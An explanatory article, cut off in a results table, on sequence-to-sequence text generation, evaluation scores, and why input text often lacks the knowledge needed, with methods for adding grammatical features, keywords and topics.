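# Why the input text is often not enough for text generation, and the ways of adding knowledge to sequence-to-sequence models

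## How a sequence-to-sequence model works, and where its knowledge can come from

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one text as input and generates another. For example, it can translate an English sentence into French, answer a question, or summarize a document. Both texts can be any length, and the model processes them as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The design dates from 2014, when researchers first used it for machine translation. Today's chatbots do the same job on a much larger scale, generating a reply to a prompt one token at a time.

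A sequence-to-sequence model can draw only on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Many researchers have argued that these sources are often not enough, and since about 2016 they have tried to add the missing knowledge from keywords, databases, networks of facts and search results. To judge whether a model needs that help, one has to know how it turns input into output.

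### Encoder and decoder

In the original design, an encoder turns the input text into numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into output text. The name "encoder-decoder" comes from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), where the network mostly scored phrase pairs for an older kind of translation system. A few months later, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a network to write whole translations by itself.

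Their encoder processes the sentence one word at a time, computing a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word and the previous state. The state after the last word represents the whole sentence in 8,000 numbers, regardless of its length. The decoder starts from that state and computes a probability for each of the 80,000 words in its output vocabulary. One word is added to the output and fed back into the decoder, which then computes probabilities for the next word. This repeats until the decoder produces a special end-of-sentence token.

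If X is the input and Y the output, made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In an example with invented numbers, a model receives the input "My skin is so dry". It gives "Me" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "too" 0.5 after "Me", and the end token 0.9 after "Me too". The reply "Me too" then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09.

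No computer can check every possible output to find the most probable one, so translation systems use a shortcut called beam search. The program keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps only the most probable results. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit by keeping two. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability instead. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains that they do this because always taking the most likely token produces generic and repetitive text.

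### What training rewards

Training adjusts the weights so that outputs written by people become more probable. The quantity it tries to make small is the negative log-likelihood:

Loss = −log P(Y | X) = −[log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | X, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | X, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

If a person actually replied "Me too", the loss in the example is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 2.41 (using natural logarithms). The loss would be zero if the model had given each of those tokens a probability of 1. At each step of training, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing.

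Nothing in this formula measures whether the text is true. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same loss trains large language models to produce predictable, coherent text but cannot enforce correctness. The loss also favours replies that suit many inputs. In *Topic Aware Neural Response Generation*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2016) attribute the dull replies of early neural chatbots to this, since phrases like "me too" and "I see" are so common in conversation data.

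### Attention

Squeezing a sentence of any length into one fixed list of numbers looks like a bottleneck, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, set out to remove it. They kept one vector for each input word, h₁ to hₙ, and had the decoder compute a fresh mixture of them for every word of the output. This mixture is the context vector:

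cₜ = αₜ₁h₁ + αₜ₂h₂ + … + αₜₙhₙ

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / [exp(eₜ₁) + exp(eₜ₂) + … + exp(eₜₙ)]

Here eₜᵢ is a score for how well input word i matches what the decoder is about to write. A small network computes it from hᵢ and the decoder's previous state, and this network is trained together with the rest of the model. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. With three input words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the context vector consists mostly of the first word's vector.

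With the same training data, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 17.82 to 26.75, a large gain. Long sentences benefited most. One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit a patient to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The model without attention started well but departed from the original meaning halfway through, ending with the French for "based on his state of health".

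The bottleneck was perhaps less serious than this suggests. Sutskever and colleagues used a model without attention and raised its BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 by reversing the order of the input words. The model also had little trouble with long sentences. But it had four layers and a far larger vocabulary, so the like-for-like comparison by Bahdanau and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of attention.

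Attention helps the model use its input, but it cannot supply a fact that the input lacks. However, the same formula works on any set of stored vectors, and much of the added knowledge enters these models this way. Xing and colleagues, for instance, used a second attention over a list of topic words alongside the usual one over the message. The transformer, the network type behind most current language models, relies on attention even more heavily and uses it to relate the tokens of a text to one another.

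### The prompt as input

Models such as GPT, Claude and Llama have no separate encoder. A single decoder takes in the prompt and continues it, which Jurafsky and Martin call conditional generation. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next token is "Charles". After "Charles" is added to the text, the most likely next token is "Darwin". The product formula above still holds, with the prompt as X.

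Having an encoder seems to matter less than the near-universal switch to decoder-only models would suggest. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both kinds on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion weights. The decoder-only models made better use of computing power in this first phase. After instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran more efficiently. Eight billion weights is small by present standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Still, it gives little reason to treat the two kinds as fundamentally different when considering what an input leaves out. The amount of text models are trained on has changed far more since 2016 than their architecture has.

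### Perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE

Most claims that added knowledge helps rest on one of three scores, and each has a blind spot.

Perplexity measures how little probability a model gives to the correct text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. For "Me too" plus the end token, it is exp(2.41 / 3), or about 2.2, as if the model were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it can only be safely compared between models that split text the same way. It is also computed on text that someone else wrote, not on the model's own output. For example, Xing and colleagues reported the same perplexity, 133.11, for two chatbots that gave different replies, because the chatbots differed only in a final re-ranking step. The version of their system with the best perplexity was also not the one that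 human raters liked best.

BLEU scores the output itself by measuring what share of its words and short phrases also occur in a human reference, and it lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The full version counts runs of up to four words over a whole test set, but this example uses only single words and pairs. Suppose the reference is "then moisturize your skin". The sensible output "then hydrate your skin" matches on three of four words and one of three pairs, so it scores 0.5, the geometric mean of 3/4 and 1/3. The absurd output "then moisturize your car" scores higher, at 0.71, because it also matches on three words but on two pairs.

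This does limited harm in translation, because the source sentence determines most of what a good output can contain, but it is a serious problem in conversation. Xing and colleagues did not use BLEU, citing earlier work which found that it correlated only weakly with human judgement of chat replies. They had three people rate the replies instead.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. If the reference is "storm closes airport", then "the storm closes the main airport" and "the storm never closes the airport" both get a recall of 100%, because each contains all three words. Papers often report a version that also penalizes extra words, which discourages padding but doesn't detect that "never" reverses the meaning.

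### The claim that the input is not enough

Yu, Zhu and colleagues made the best-known statement of this argument in *A Survey of Knowledge-Enhanced Text Generation* (2020; final version 2022): "the input text alone often provides limited knowledge to generate the desired output". They argue that people draw on things they learned elsewhere when they talk or write, while a plain encoder-decoder has only the sequence it encodes to work from. In their example, a plain model answers the remark "My skin is so dry" with "Me too" or "Oh my god!", while a topic-aware model advises the speaker to hydrate and moisturize.

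The example comes from Xing and colleagues. The plain model in their test produced "Oh my god oh my god". "Me too" came from the variant with the re-ranking step, an earlier method designed to avoid trivial replies. The advice to moisturize came from a model that also received a list of words related to the topic of the message. Across the test set, raters found 32.3% of the plain model's replies both relevant and informative, compared with 44.7% for the topic-aware model. The share they found unusable hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%, so the topic words mostly turned bland replies into informative ones.

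Yu and colleagues state the general problem with three letters. A system receives an input X and has to generate an output Y. It also has access to additional knowledge K, and the task is to use K to generate a better Y. Where the knowledge serves as a further condition on the output, the decoder computes

P(Y | X, K) = p(y₁ | X, K) × p(y₂ | X, K, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, K, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

which is the old formula with K next to X at every step. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards information-rich, logical text generation with knowledge-enhanced neural models*, use an almost identical one, but their added knowledge is always a set of outside facts. These can be passages of text or triples, facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). The K of Yu and colleagues is wider. It takes in internal knowledge, which a program computes from the input itself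 (keywords, topics, grammatical features, a graph of how the parts of the text relate), as well as external knowledge from databases, knowledge graphs or other documents.

The argument soon appeared almost word for word in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (Alsmadi, 2021), a review of a neighbouring field. The review lists attention, memory, linguistic features, graphs, pretrained models and multi-task learning as remedies, but does not test any of them.

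The distinction between internal and external knowledge is not sharp. Yu and colleagues classify topics as internal knowledge, but the topic words in the dry-skin example came from a statistical model that Xing and colleagues had trained on 30 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. None of those posts were part of the conversation data. The model identified the topic from the message, but it had learned the topic's words from the Weibo posts. Two of those words, "hydrate" and "moisturize", do not appear in the message.

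A fact that the model needs can be in the input, in the weights, or in a source added when the model runs. For the answer about *The Origin of Species*, the name Darwin may be in the input because the user pasted in a paragraph that mentions him. It may be in the weights because the model learned it in pretraining, the long first phase of predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. Or something may add it when the model runs, such as a search program that puts an encyclopedia passage in front of the question, or a table of stored facts from which the decoder can copy words. The full expression is P(Y | X, K; θ), where X is the input, K is the knowledge added when the model runs, and θ is the weights. A prompt does not change θ, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so a fact that arrives through X or K has to be supplied again the next time. In a decoder-only model, the passage and the question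 usually enter the network as one sequence of tokens, so the system's designers decide which part counts as X and which as K.

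## Why the input often does not determine the output

In simple cases, one can calculate exactly how much an input leaves open. Imagine an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. It has studied some training data D and assigns the best possible probabilities to the output Y, given the input X. It still has some loss on average, because the same input can go with different outputs. The lowest average loss it can reach is the conditional entropy:

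H(Y | X, D) = average of −log₂ P(Y | X, D)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. Added knowledge K lowers this minimum by the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; K | X, D) = H(Y | X, D) − H(Y | X, K, D)

Suppose the question is where a little-known painter was born, and the training data leaves eight towns equally likely. The learner gives each town a probability of 1/8, so its loss is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A search program then adds a passage that names the right town 80% of the time and is otherwise blank. When the passage names the town, the loss is zero. A blank is equally likely for every town, so it leaves all eight equally likely and the loss at 3 bits. The average loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 bits, which is 2.4 bits lower than without the passage. The learner's best guess is now right 82.5% of the time, up from 12.5%.

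A misleading passage leaves more uncertainty than a blank one. If the passage names one of the seven wrong towns in the other 20% of cases, and the learner can't tell when this happens, about 1.28 bits of uncertainty remain. In practice nobody knows these percentages, so researchers judge whether each passage contains enough information to answer the question, which they call sufficient context.

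Now suppose K is a grammatical tag, such as a label marking "born" as a verb. A program computed the tag from the question, so the ideal learner could have computed it too, and the loss stays at 3 bits. Any keyword, topic or sentence diagram that depends only on the input also leaves the loss unchanged. The topic words in the dry-skin example are different, because the model that supplied them had learned from 30 million other posts.

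These formulas depend on the training data D as well as the input X. If a page in D names the painter's town, the ideal learner has no loss to begin with, so a passage retrieved from that page does not help it. A real model may still benefit, because it forgets some of its training data. For added knowledge to help the ideal learner, the fact must be missing from both the input and what the learner learned in training.

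### Usable information

Real models have limited computing power, which is why a grammatical tag can help them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal learner with a limited family of models, V. The lowest loss is now the lowest that any model in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X), for any model f in V

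The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible model, these become the ordinary entropy and mutual information. Otherwise, they can be very different. Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the original, but a realistic one learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Under a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, computations on X cannot add information about Y. Usable information does not obey this theorem, since decryption makes the message far more useful to a reader with limited computing power.

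In the painter example, suppose the question contained the town's name in a cipher. The ideal learner would have no loss, while a model unable to break the cipher would still have a loss of 3 bits. A program that deciphered the name and added it to the question would reduce the model's loss to zero without using any outside source. Grammatical tags and keywords can also reduce loss this way, but on a smaller scale.

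Such features therefore can't help a stronger model as much. They can at most close the gap between the lowest loss the model family can reach and the ideal learner's loss, and that gap shrinks as the family grows. In theory they can't do harm, because the definition requires V to include models that ignore the extra input. But training doesn't always find those models, so a useless feature can make a real system worse.

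Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, extended the measurement to models that generate text. They trained one copy of a model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then compared the probabilities each gave to the correct outputs for new examples. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the full tweets held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label. The offensive words alone held 0.563 bits, so a word list captured most of that information.

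A model can fail because a fact is missing, as with the painter's town, or because the information is in the input but hard to extract, as with the cipher. The input can also leave out what the user intends. "Write a poem for my sister" allows thousands of good poems, and no encyclopedia shows which one the user has in mind. Entropy does not distinguish missing facts from missing intention. Eight equally likely replies to a remark have an entropy of 3 bits, and so do eight equally likely towns, even though all the replies may be good and only one town is correct. High entropy by itself therefore does not prove that the model will write something bad.

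### Missing facts in summaries and biographies

The best evidence of missing facts comes from checking human-written outputs against their inputs. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 random articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article, three trained annotators read the journalist's summary and four written by models, and marked every part of a summary that the article did not support. They accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article.

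Summarization researchers call such unsupported content hallucination, even if it is true. Intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the article, and extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not there. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word. The last column also counts summaries with unsupported content that all three annotators found to be true, using sources such as Wikipedia.

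| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Fully supported | Supported or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not checked |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network with topic information | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
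| Pretrained transformer | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

The journalists added information from outside the article about as often as the models did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined these additions in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. Of the 500 summaries, 35.9% contained a name or other entity that was not in the article, and 18.2% contained a number that was not in it.

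Much of this comes from how the collection was designed. It uses the sentence that introduced each article as the "summary", and journalists often put facts there that they don't repeat later in the article. The 76.9% therefore shows that the article doesn't determine its introductory sentence, but someone could still write a good summary using only facts from the article.

This still affects models, because the training loss rewards them for predicting names and dates that they may have no way of knowing. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, a version of GPT trained on XSum correctly added that the election was in 2016, a year that is in the journalist's summary but not in the article. It also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Such additions were usually false. Even for the pretrained transformer, which did best, 73.1% of summaries had unsupported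 content, and only 7.8% of all summaries had unsupported content but were true.

The intrinsic errors are better evidence that information in the input can be hard to extract. They occurred in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries but 7.4% of the journalists'. For example, in one model's summary Sadiq Khan was the "former London mayor", although in the article Boris Johnson was the current mayor and Khan was a likely candidate.

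Chen and colleagues tried to repair summaries using only the article, with a program that replaced suspicious names and numbers with others of the same type from the text. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share that the article fully supported rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, but the share with intrinsic errors also rose, from 1.7% to 29.1%. When the right fact wasn't in the article, the program could only pick a wrong one, as when it changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87 to 39. The changed summaries also scored lower on ROUGE, because the journalists' summaries contained some of the same unsupported details that the program had removed.

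Biographies have a similar problem. WikiBio pairs tables of facts about people with text from their Wikipedia articles. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three workers to judge whether each table supported everything in its reference text. By majority vote, 62% of the references included information the table did not support. The exact figure is uncertain because the workers often disagreed about what one can infer from a table (their kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

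One reference text describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The input table lists his instrument and his birthplace, Seattle, but not the band. No model could get "Silkworm" from that table, yet BLEU can reward a model for guessing. Dhingra and colleagues wrote a false description that put him in "the California band Grateful Dead", and it scored 0.79, higher than the 0.73 for a true one, "a drummer from Seattle, Washington".

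They also had people compare the output of 16 systems, and found that ROUGE tended to rank versions of the same model in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.59 with human judgement. A new score that checks the text against the table as well as the reference reached 0.76. So when references contain facts that the input lacks, the usual scores may favour a model that invents such facts over one that leaves them out.

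This mismatch can be avoided. In the WebNLG collection, people wrote the reference texts to describe a few given triples, and these references covered far more of the input, often all of it. XSum and WikiBio reused text written for another purpose, so they are poor guides to how often facts are missing in general.

### Many valid replies

In conversation, a message can also have several good replies. If someone asks "What are you going to do?", "having lunch" and "watching movies" are both good answers, and a chatbot has no fact to look up that would decide between them. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) suspected in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* that this was why chatbots were dull while translation systems of the same design were not.

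To test the idea, they made translation more like conversation. They took 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs and shuffled the German sentences among 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the pairs, so that the English sentences in those pairs no longer determined the German ones. They changed nothing else about the model or its training. With intact data, the model's translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones. This fell to 96.6% with half the pairs shuffled, 92.6% with three quarters and 74.0% with all of them. The translations also used more common and less varied words. A chatbot of the same design, trained on film dialogue, wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones.

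This is good evidence that a looser link between input and output can produce short, bland text. It is weaker evidence of how much of the dullness in real chatbots comes from that looser link. Random German sentences are not alternative translations, whereas "having lunch" and "watching movies" are alternative replies, and the output was only slightly shorter even with three quarters of the data shuffled. Wei and colleagues call the loose link one possible cause.

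The way a system chooses its output also matters. Suppose people answer a question with "I don't know" 20% of the time and with each of ten specific replies 8% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly will always produce "I don't know" if it picks the most probable reply, even though people give a specific reply 80% of the time.

### Whether the training objective is to blame

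A rival explanation is that the model already has what it needs for a better reply, but its objective favours the dull one. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) made this case with a chatbot trained on film subtitles. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the chatbot's replies. Its candidate replies also included specific answers, but these ranked lower. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five".

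Their remedy is to choose the reply Y with the highest value of

log P(Y | X) − λ log P(Y)

where P(Y) is how common the reply is in general and λ sets the size of the penalty for common replies. With λ = 1, this measures how much more likely the message makes the reply. As an invented example, let "I don't know" have a probability of 0.02 after a message and 0.01 in general, and let a specific reply have 0.01 and 0.0001. The ordinary rule prefers "I don't know". With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms, "I don't know" scores −1.61 and the specific reply scores 0, so the specific reply wins.

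Li and colleagues trained their models in the usual way and used the new rule only when choosing replies. One version penalizes common words near the start of the reply. The other re-ranks a long list of candidates using a second model that predicts the message from the reply. This re-ranking produced "Me too" in the dry-skin example. On Twitter conversations, it raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the variety of word pairs. Human judges also preferred its replies by a small margin, although they had been told to favour specific replies.

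Some of the dullness comes from the rule for choosing the output, so changing that rule can reduce it without adding knowledge. But a new rule can't supply a missing fact. For "What is your name?", the subtitle chatbot's new candidates included "Blue!", "Peter", "Tyler" and "Daniel". These are less dull than "I don't know", but they are guesses, because the chatbot had no name.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* that the problem starts in training. They split the task into choosing a reply's words and ordering them. When a message has many different replies, the probability is divided among them, and the words they have in common, such as "I" and "is", get the most. Under strong assumptions about word frequencies, they also derived that word order then depends little on the message.

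To counter this, they added a penalty to the training loss that applies unless the real reply is more probable than a randomly chosen one by a set margin. They trained on about 6 million message-reply pairs from the Chinese site Douban and had three people rate replies to 100 messages:

| System | Unusable | Usable but generic | Relevant and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
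| With mutual-information re-ranking | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% |
| With the new training penalty | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% |

Re-ranking made little difference here, while the training penalty raised the share of informative replies by more than 9 percentage points. Topic words raised it by about 12 points in the experiment by Xing and colleagues. The two experiments used different data and raters, so they don't show which method is better. But a rise in informative replies is weak evidence that the model lacked knowledge, since changing the loss can have a similar effect.

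Frequent generic replies in the training data are another possible cause. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) calculated the entropy of each message from the different replies it received, and of each reply from the different messages it followed. "What did you do today?" has high entropy as a message, and "I don't know" as a reply. They removed high-entropy messages, high-entropy replies or both from DailyDialog, a collection of 90,000 everyday utterances, and trained a transformer on the rest.

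Removing generic replies cut the data by only 7% but improved 16 of 17 automatic scores, and the average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. Removing open-ended messages helped less, which suggests that they are not the main cause of dull replies. This comparison deserves little weight, however, because the method can detect an open-ended message only if it occurs more than once, and most messages in the collection had a single reply. Csaky and colleagues also did no human evaluation, and many of their scores kept improving long after the model had begun to memorize its training data.

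The objective can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss produced translations of nearly full length when Wei and colleagues left the data intact. The objective leads to dull text mainly when many outputs are valid. In those cases, added knowledge can help by narrowing the choice, if it is relevant to what the user wants.

### Underspecified prompts

The same gap arises with current language models when a prompt leaves out part of what the user wants. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied this in deep research agents, which search for documents over many steps and write a long report with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. The junior researchers added information in 176 of 203 questions that they reworded after seeing an answer. The original question had left out the scope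 (such as a period or place) in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

They then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks. One rewrite replaced "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Three agents answered both versions, and a judge model scored every answer against the full question. Removing the scope or the precise terms significantly lowered the scores of most agents on most benchmarks, while removing preferences mattered less. Even with all three kinds of detail removed, the share of citations that supported their claims changed by at most about 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

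Some loss was inevitable because the judge graded the answers against requirements that the agents never saw. With less information, the agents searched more widely and found more new documents, but more of their search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read. The agents presumably guessed these terms from what they had learned in training. They could not find out which pain relievers this user meant by searching documents that don't record it.

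The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, their answers still lost more than those of agents that showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because the questions were harder to guess. Su and Cardie (2026) likewise found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that language models rarely ask clarifying questions, but they also found that the models do recognize ambiguity. The two results are compatible because Wen and colleagues judged awareness only by what the agents wrote.

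Vague questions also distort the tests that researchers use to measure what models know. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), whose title does not specify which championship or when, used a language model as a classifier and found that such questions make up about 16% of TriviaQA and over 50% of FRAMES, two question-answering benchmarks. Models did worse on these questions, and improved when the questions were reworded to be specific without changing the expected answer. Added details can also serve as clues, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing ambiguity. Still, a wrong answer on these benchmarks does not always mean that the model lacks the fact.

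A record of the user's earlier requests may help a model guess what a vague prompt means, but only the user can confirm it. *Curiosity by Design* describes a 2025 coding assistant that asks clarification questions. It also reports that an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, improved results on coding tasks just by prompting a model to ask questions when it was uncertain.

The harder problem is choosing what to ask. A request for a picture of a family having breakfast leaves almost everything open, and nobody wants to answer fifty questions about it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) values a question by its expected effect on the user's outcome. If U(y) is how satisfied the user would be with output y, decision theory gives this value as

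Value of a question = average over its answers of [highest expected U(y) given the answer] − highest expected U(y) without asking

The value of asking about a missing detail is different from the number of bits in the answer. If eight breakfast dishes are equally likely, learning which one the family is eating provides 3 bits, but asking is useless if the user doesn't care. Whether the family has two or three children is only 1 bit if both are equally likely, but it may decide whether the user can use the picture at all.

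One way to train a model to ask well is to start from a complete description of what a user wants, remove some of the details and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A program that still has the full description plays the user and answers the model's questions. Models trained this way became substantially better at getting the information they needed, including from human users.

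## Features computed from the input: grammar, keywords and topics

The easiest knowledge to add is what another program can work out from the input. A tagger can label each word as a noun or a verb, a parser can find the grammatical structure of a sentence, and other programs can pick out keywords or guess the topic. An ideal learner would gain nothing from such features, but they can help a real model by replacing a computation that it does badly. From about 2016, researchers added them to many sequence-to-sequence models and usually reported better scores. Pretrained models seem to have learned much of the grammar of widely written languages, but not of languages with little text.

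### Tags joined to word vectors

Sennrich and Haddow (2016), in *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*, compared an English-to-German translation system trained on plain text with one that also received grammatical tags for the words. In the sentence "We thought a win like this might be close", the first system translated the adjective "close" as the verb "schließen" ("to shut"). The second correctly translated it as "nah".

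The tags enter the model as numbers. A network looks up each word in a table that gives it a vector, and training adjusts the vectors. Sennrich and Haddow gave each kind of tag its own table and joined the vectors end to end. Suppose the vector for "close" is (0.2, −0.5, 0.7), the one for "adjective" is (0.9, 0.1) and the one for "verb" is (−0.4, 0.8). The encoder then receives (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1) for the adjective and (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, −0.4, 0.8) for the verb, where before it received the same three numbers for both. In its simplest form, the encoder's update is

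xⱼ = [word vector ; base-form vector ; tag vector ; …]

hⱼ = tanh(W xⱼ + U hⱼ₋₁)

where hⱼ is the hidden state after token j, W and U are tables of weights, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Nothing else in the model has to change.

Their own example is the sentence "Leonidas begged in the arena". Translation systems split rare words into pieces, so suppose this one splits "Leonidas" into three and "begged" into two. Each piece gets a copy of the whole word's tags, plus a marker for its position in the word:

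| Piece | Position | Base form | Part of speech | Grammatical role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | beginning | Leonidas | proper noun | subject |
| oni | inside | Leonidas | proper noun | subject |
| das | end | Leonidas | proper noun | subject |
| beg | beginning | beg | past-tense verb | main word |
| ged | end | beg | past-tense verb | main word |
| in | whole word | in | preposition | modifier of the verb |
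| the | whole word | the | article | determiner |
| arena | whole word | arena | noun | object of the preposition |

With the full system, the BLEU score rose from 31.4 to 32.9 for German to English, from 27.8 to 28.4 for English to German, and from 23.8 to 24.8 for English to Romanian. A larger input vector can't explain these gains, because the vector has 500 numbers both with and without tags. In the full system, the vector for "beg" has 360 numbers for the piece itself, 115 for the base form, 5 for the position, 10 for the part of speech and 10 for the role.

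The features overlap, so combining them gains less than the sum of their separate gains. For example, German case endings and grammatical roles both separate subjects from objects. In English-to-German translation, part-of-speech tags alone scored higher (28.9) than all the features together.

One of the gains also disappeared when Sennrich and Haddow added millions of machine-translated sentence pairs to the training data. The English-German scores became 33.1 without the features and 33.2 with them, while the other two directions still gained a point. The extra data may explain this, but the tagger and parser may also have made more mistakes on machine-translated text. Sennrich and Haddow expected better networks to benefit less from these features, but thought languages with very little data might benefit more.

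Named-entity tags, which mark a word as a person, a place or an organization, can enter the model in the same way. With these tags, the model could distinguish "Washington" the president from "Washington" the city.

### Parse trees

A tag describes one word, while a dependency parse links the words of a sentence in a tree. In "The monkey eats a banana", "eats" is at the top, with "monkey" attached as its subject and "banana" as its object, and each article is attached to its noun. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to give such a tree to a model, including writing it out as a sequence, such as "(eats (monkey the) (banana a))", which an ordinary encoder can read.

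Another option is to adjust attention by distance in the tree, so that words far from the current focus count for less. Suppose the focus is "eats" and a word's weight halves with each link. "Eats" gets 1, "monkey" and "banana" get 1/2, and the two articles get 1/4. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives attention weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In "The monkey that stole my hat eats a banana", "monkey" is five words away from "eats" but only one link away, so it still gets 1/2 before the division. A model can also use a graph network, which passes information along the links.

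### Keywords and topics

Keywords are meant to keep the output on the main point. In some systems a second encoder reads the list of keywords, and the decoder uses its vectors together with those of the full text. The keywords can come from TextRank, which ranks words by their links to other words in the text and needs no training examples, or from a trained extractor. Nobody has to label the extractor's training data by hand, because the words that occur in both an article and its human-written summary serve as the correct keywords. If the summary is "storm closes airport", the extractor learns to pick "storm" and "airport" from the article.

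Other systems choose a keyword from a fixed list, which allows labels that do not appear in the text. For example, "If you had stopped him that day, things would have been different" can be labelled "sad" even though it does not contain that word. Yu and colleagues compare three chatbots that use emotion categories with one that does not, and find that the category mostly affected the tone of the reply. One score for emotional expression rose from 33.5 to between 72.0 and 81.0, while BLEU rose only from 1.50 to between 1.68 and 1.73.

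Topics usually come from a topic model such as latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. Xing and colleagues used a version for short texts that assigns each message just one of 200 topics. They took the topic's 100 most probable words, dropped very common ones, and gave the rest an attention of their own:

oₜ = βₜ₁k₁ + βₜ₂k₂ + … + βₜₙkₙ

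Here k₁ to kₙ are the vectors of the topic words, and oₜ is the mixture that the decoder receives at step t. The weights β come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but each score also depends on the encoder's final state, which represents the whole message. The model can therefore give little weight to topic words that don't fit the message.

The decoder also makes topic words more likely to be chosen. It gives every word an ordinary score, adds an extra score for topic words, and divides each word's score by the total to get its probability. If "me" and "hydrate" are the only candidates and each has an ordinary score of 1, both have a probability of 1/2 without the extra score. An extra score of 1 for "hydrate" raises its probability to 2/3.

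The attention mattered more than this bonus. Removing the bonus lowered the share of relevant and informative replies from 44.7% to 42.3%. Keeping the bonus but replacing the attention with the topic words' vectors joined together lowered the share to 35.9%.

Yu and colleagues collected results from many papers, with and without such features. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity, where lower is better. ROUGE-2 measures the overlap of word pairs.

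| Task and data | Added feature | Score | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Baidu Tieba | topic words | perplexity | 147.0 | 134.6 |
| Translation, NIST | topic probabilities | BLEU | 34.76 | 35.91 |
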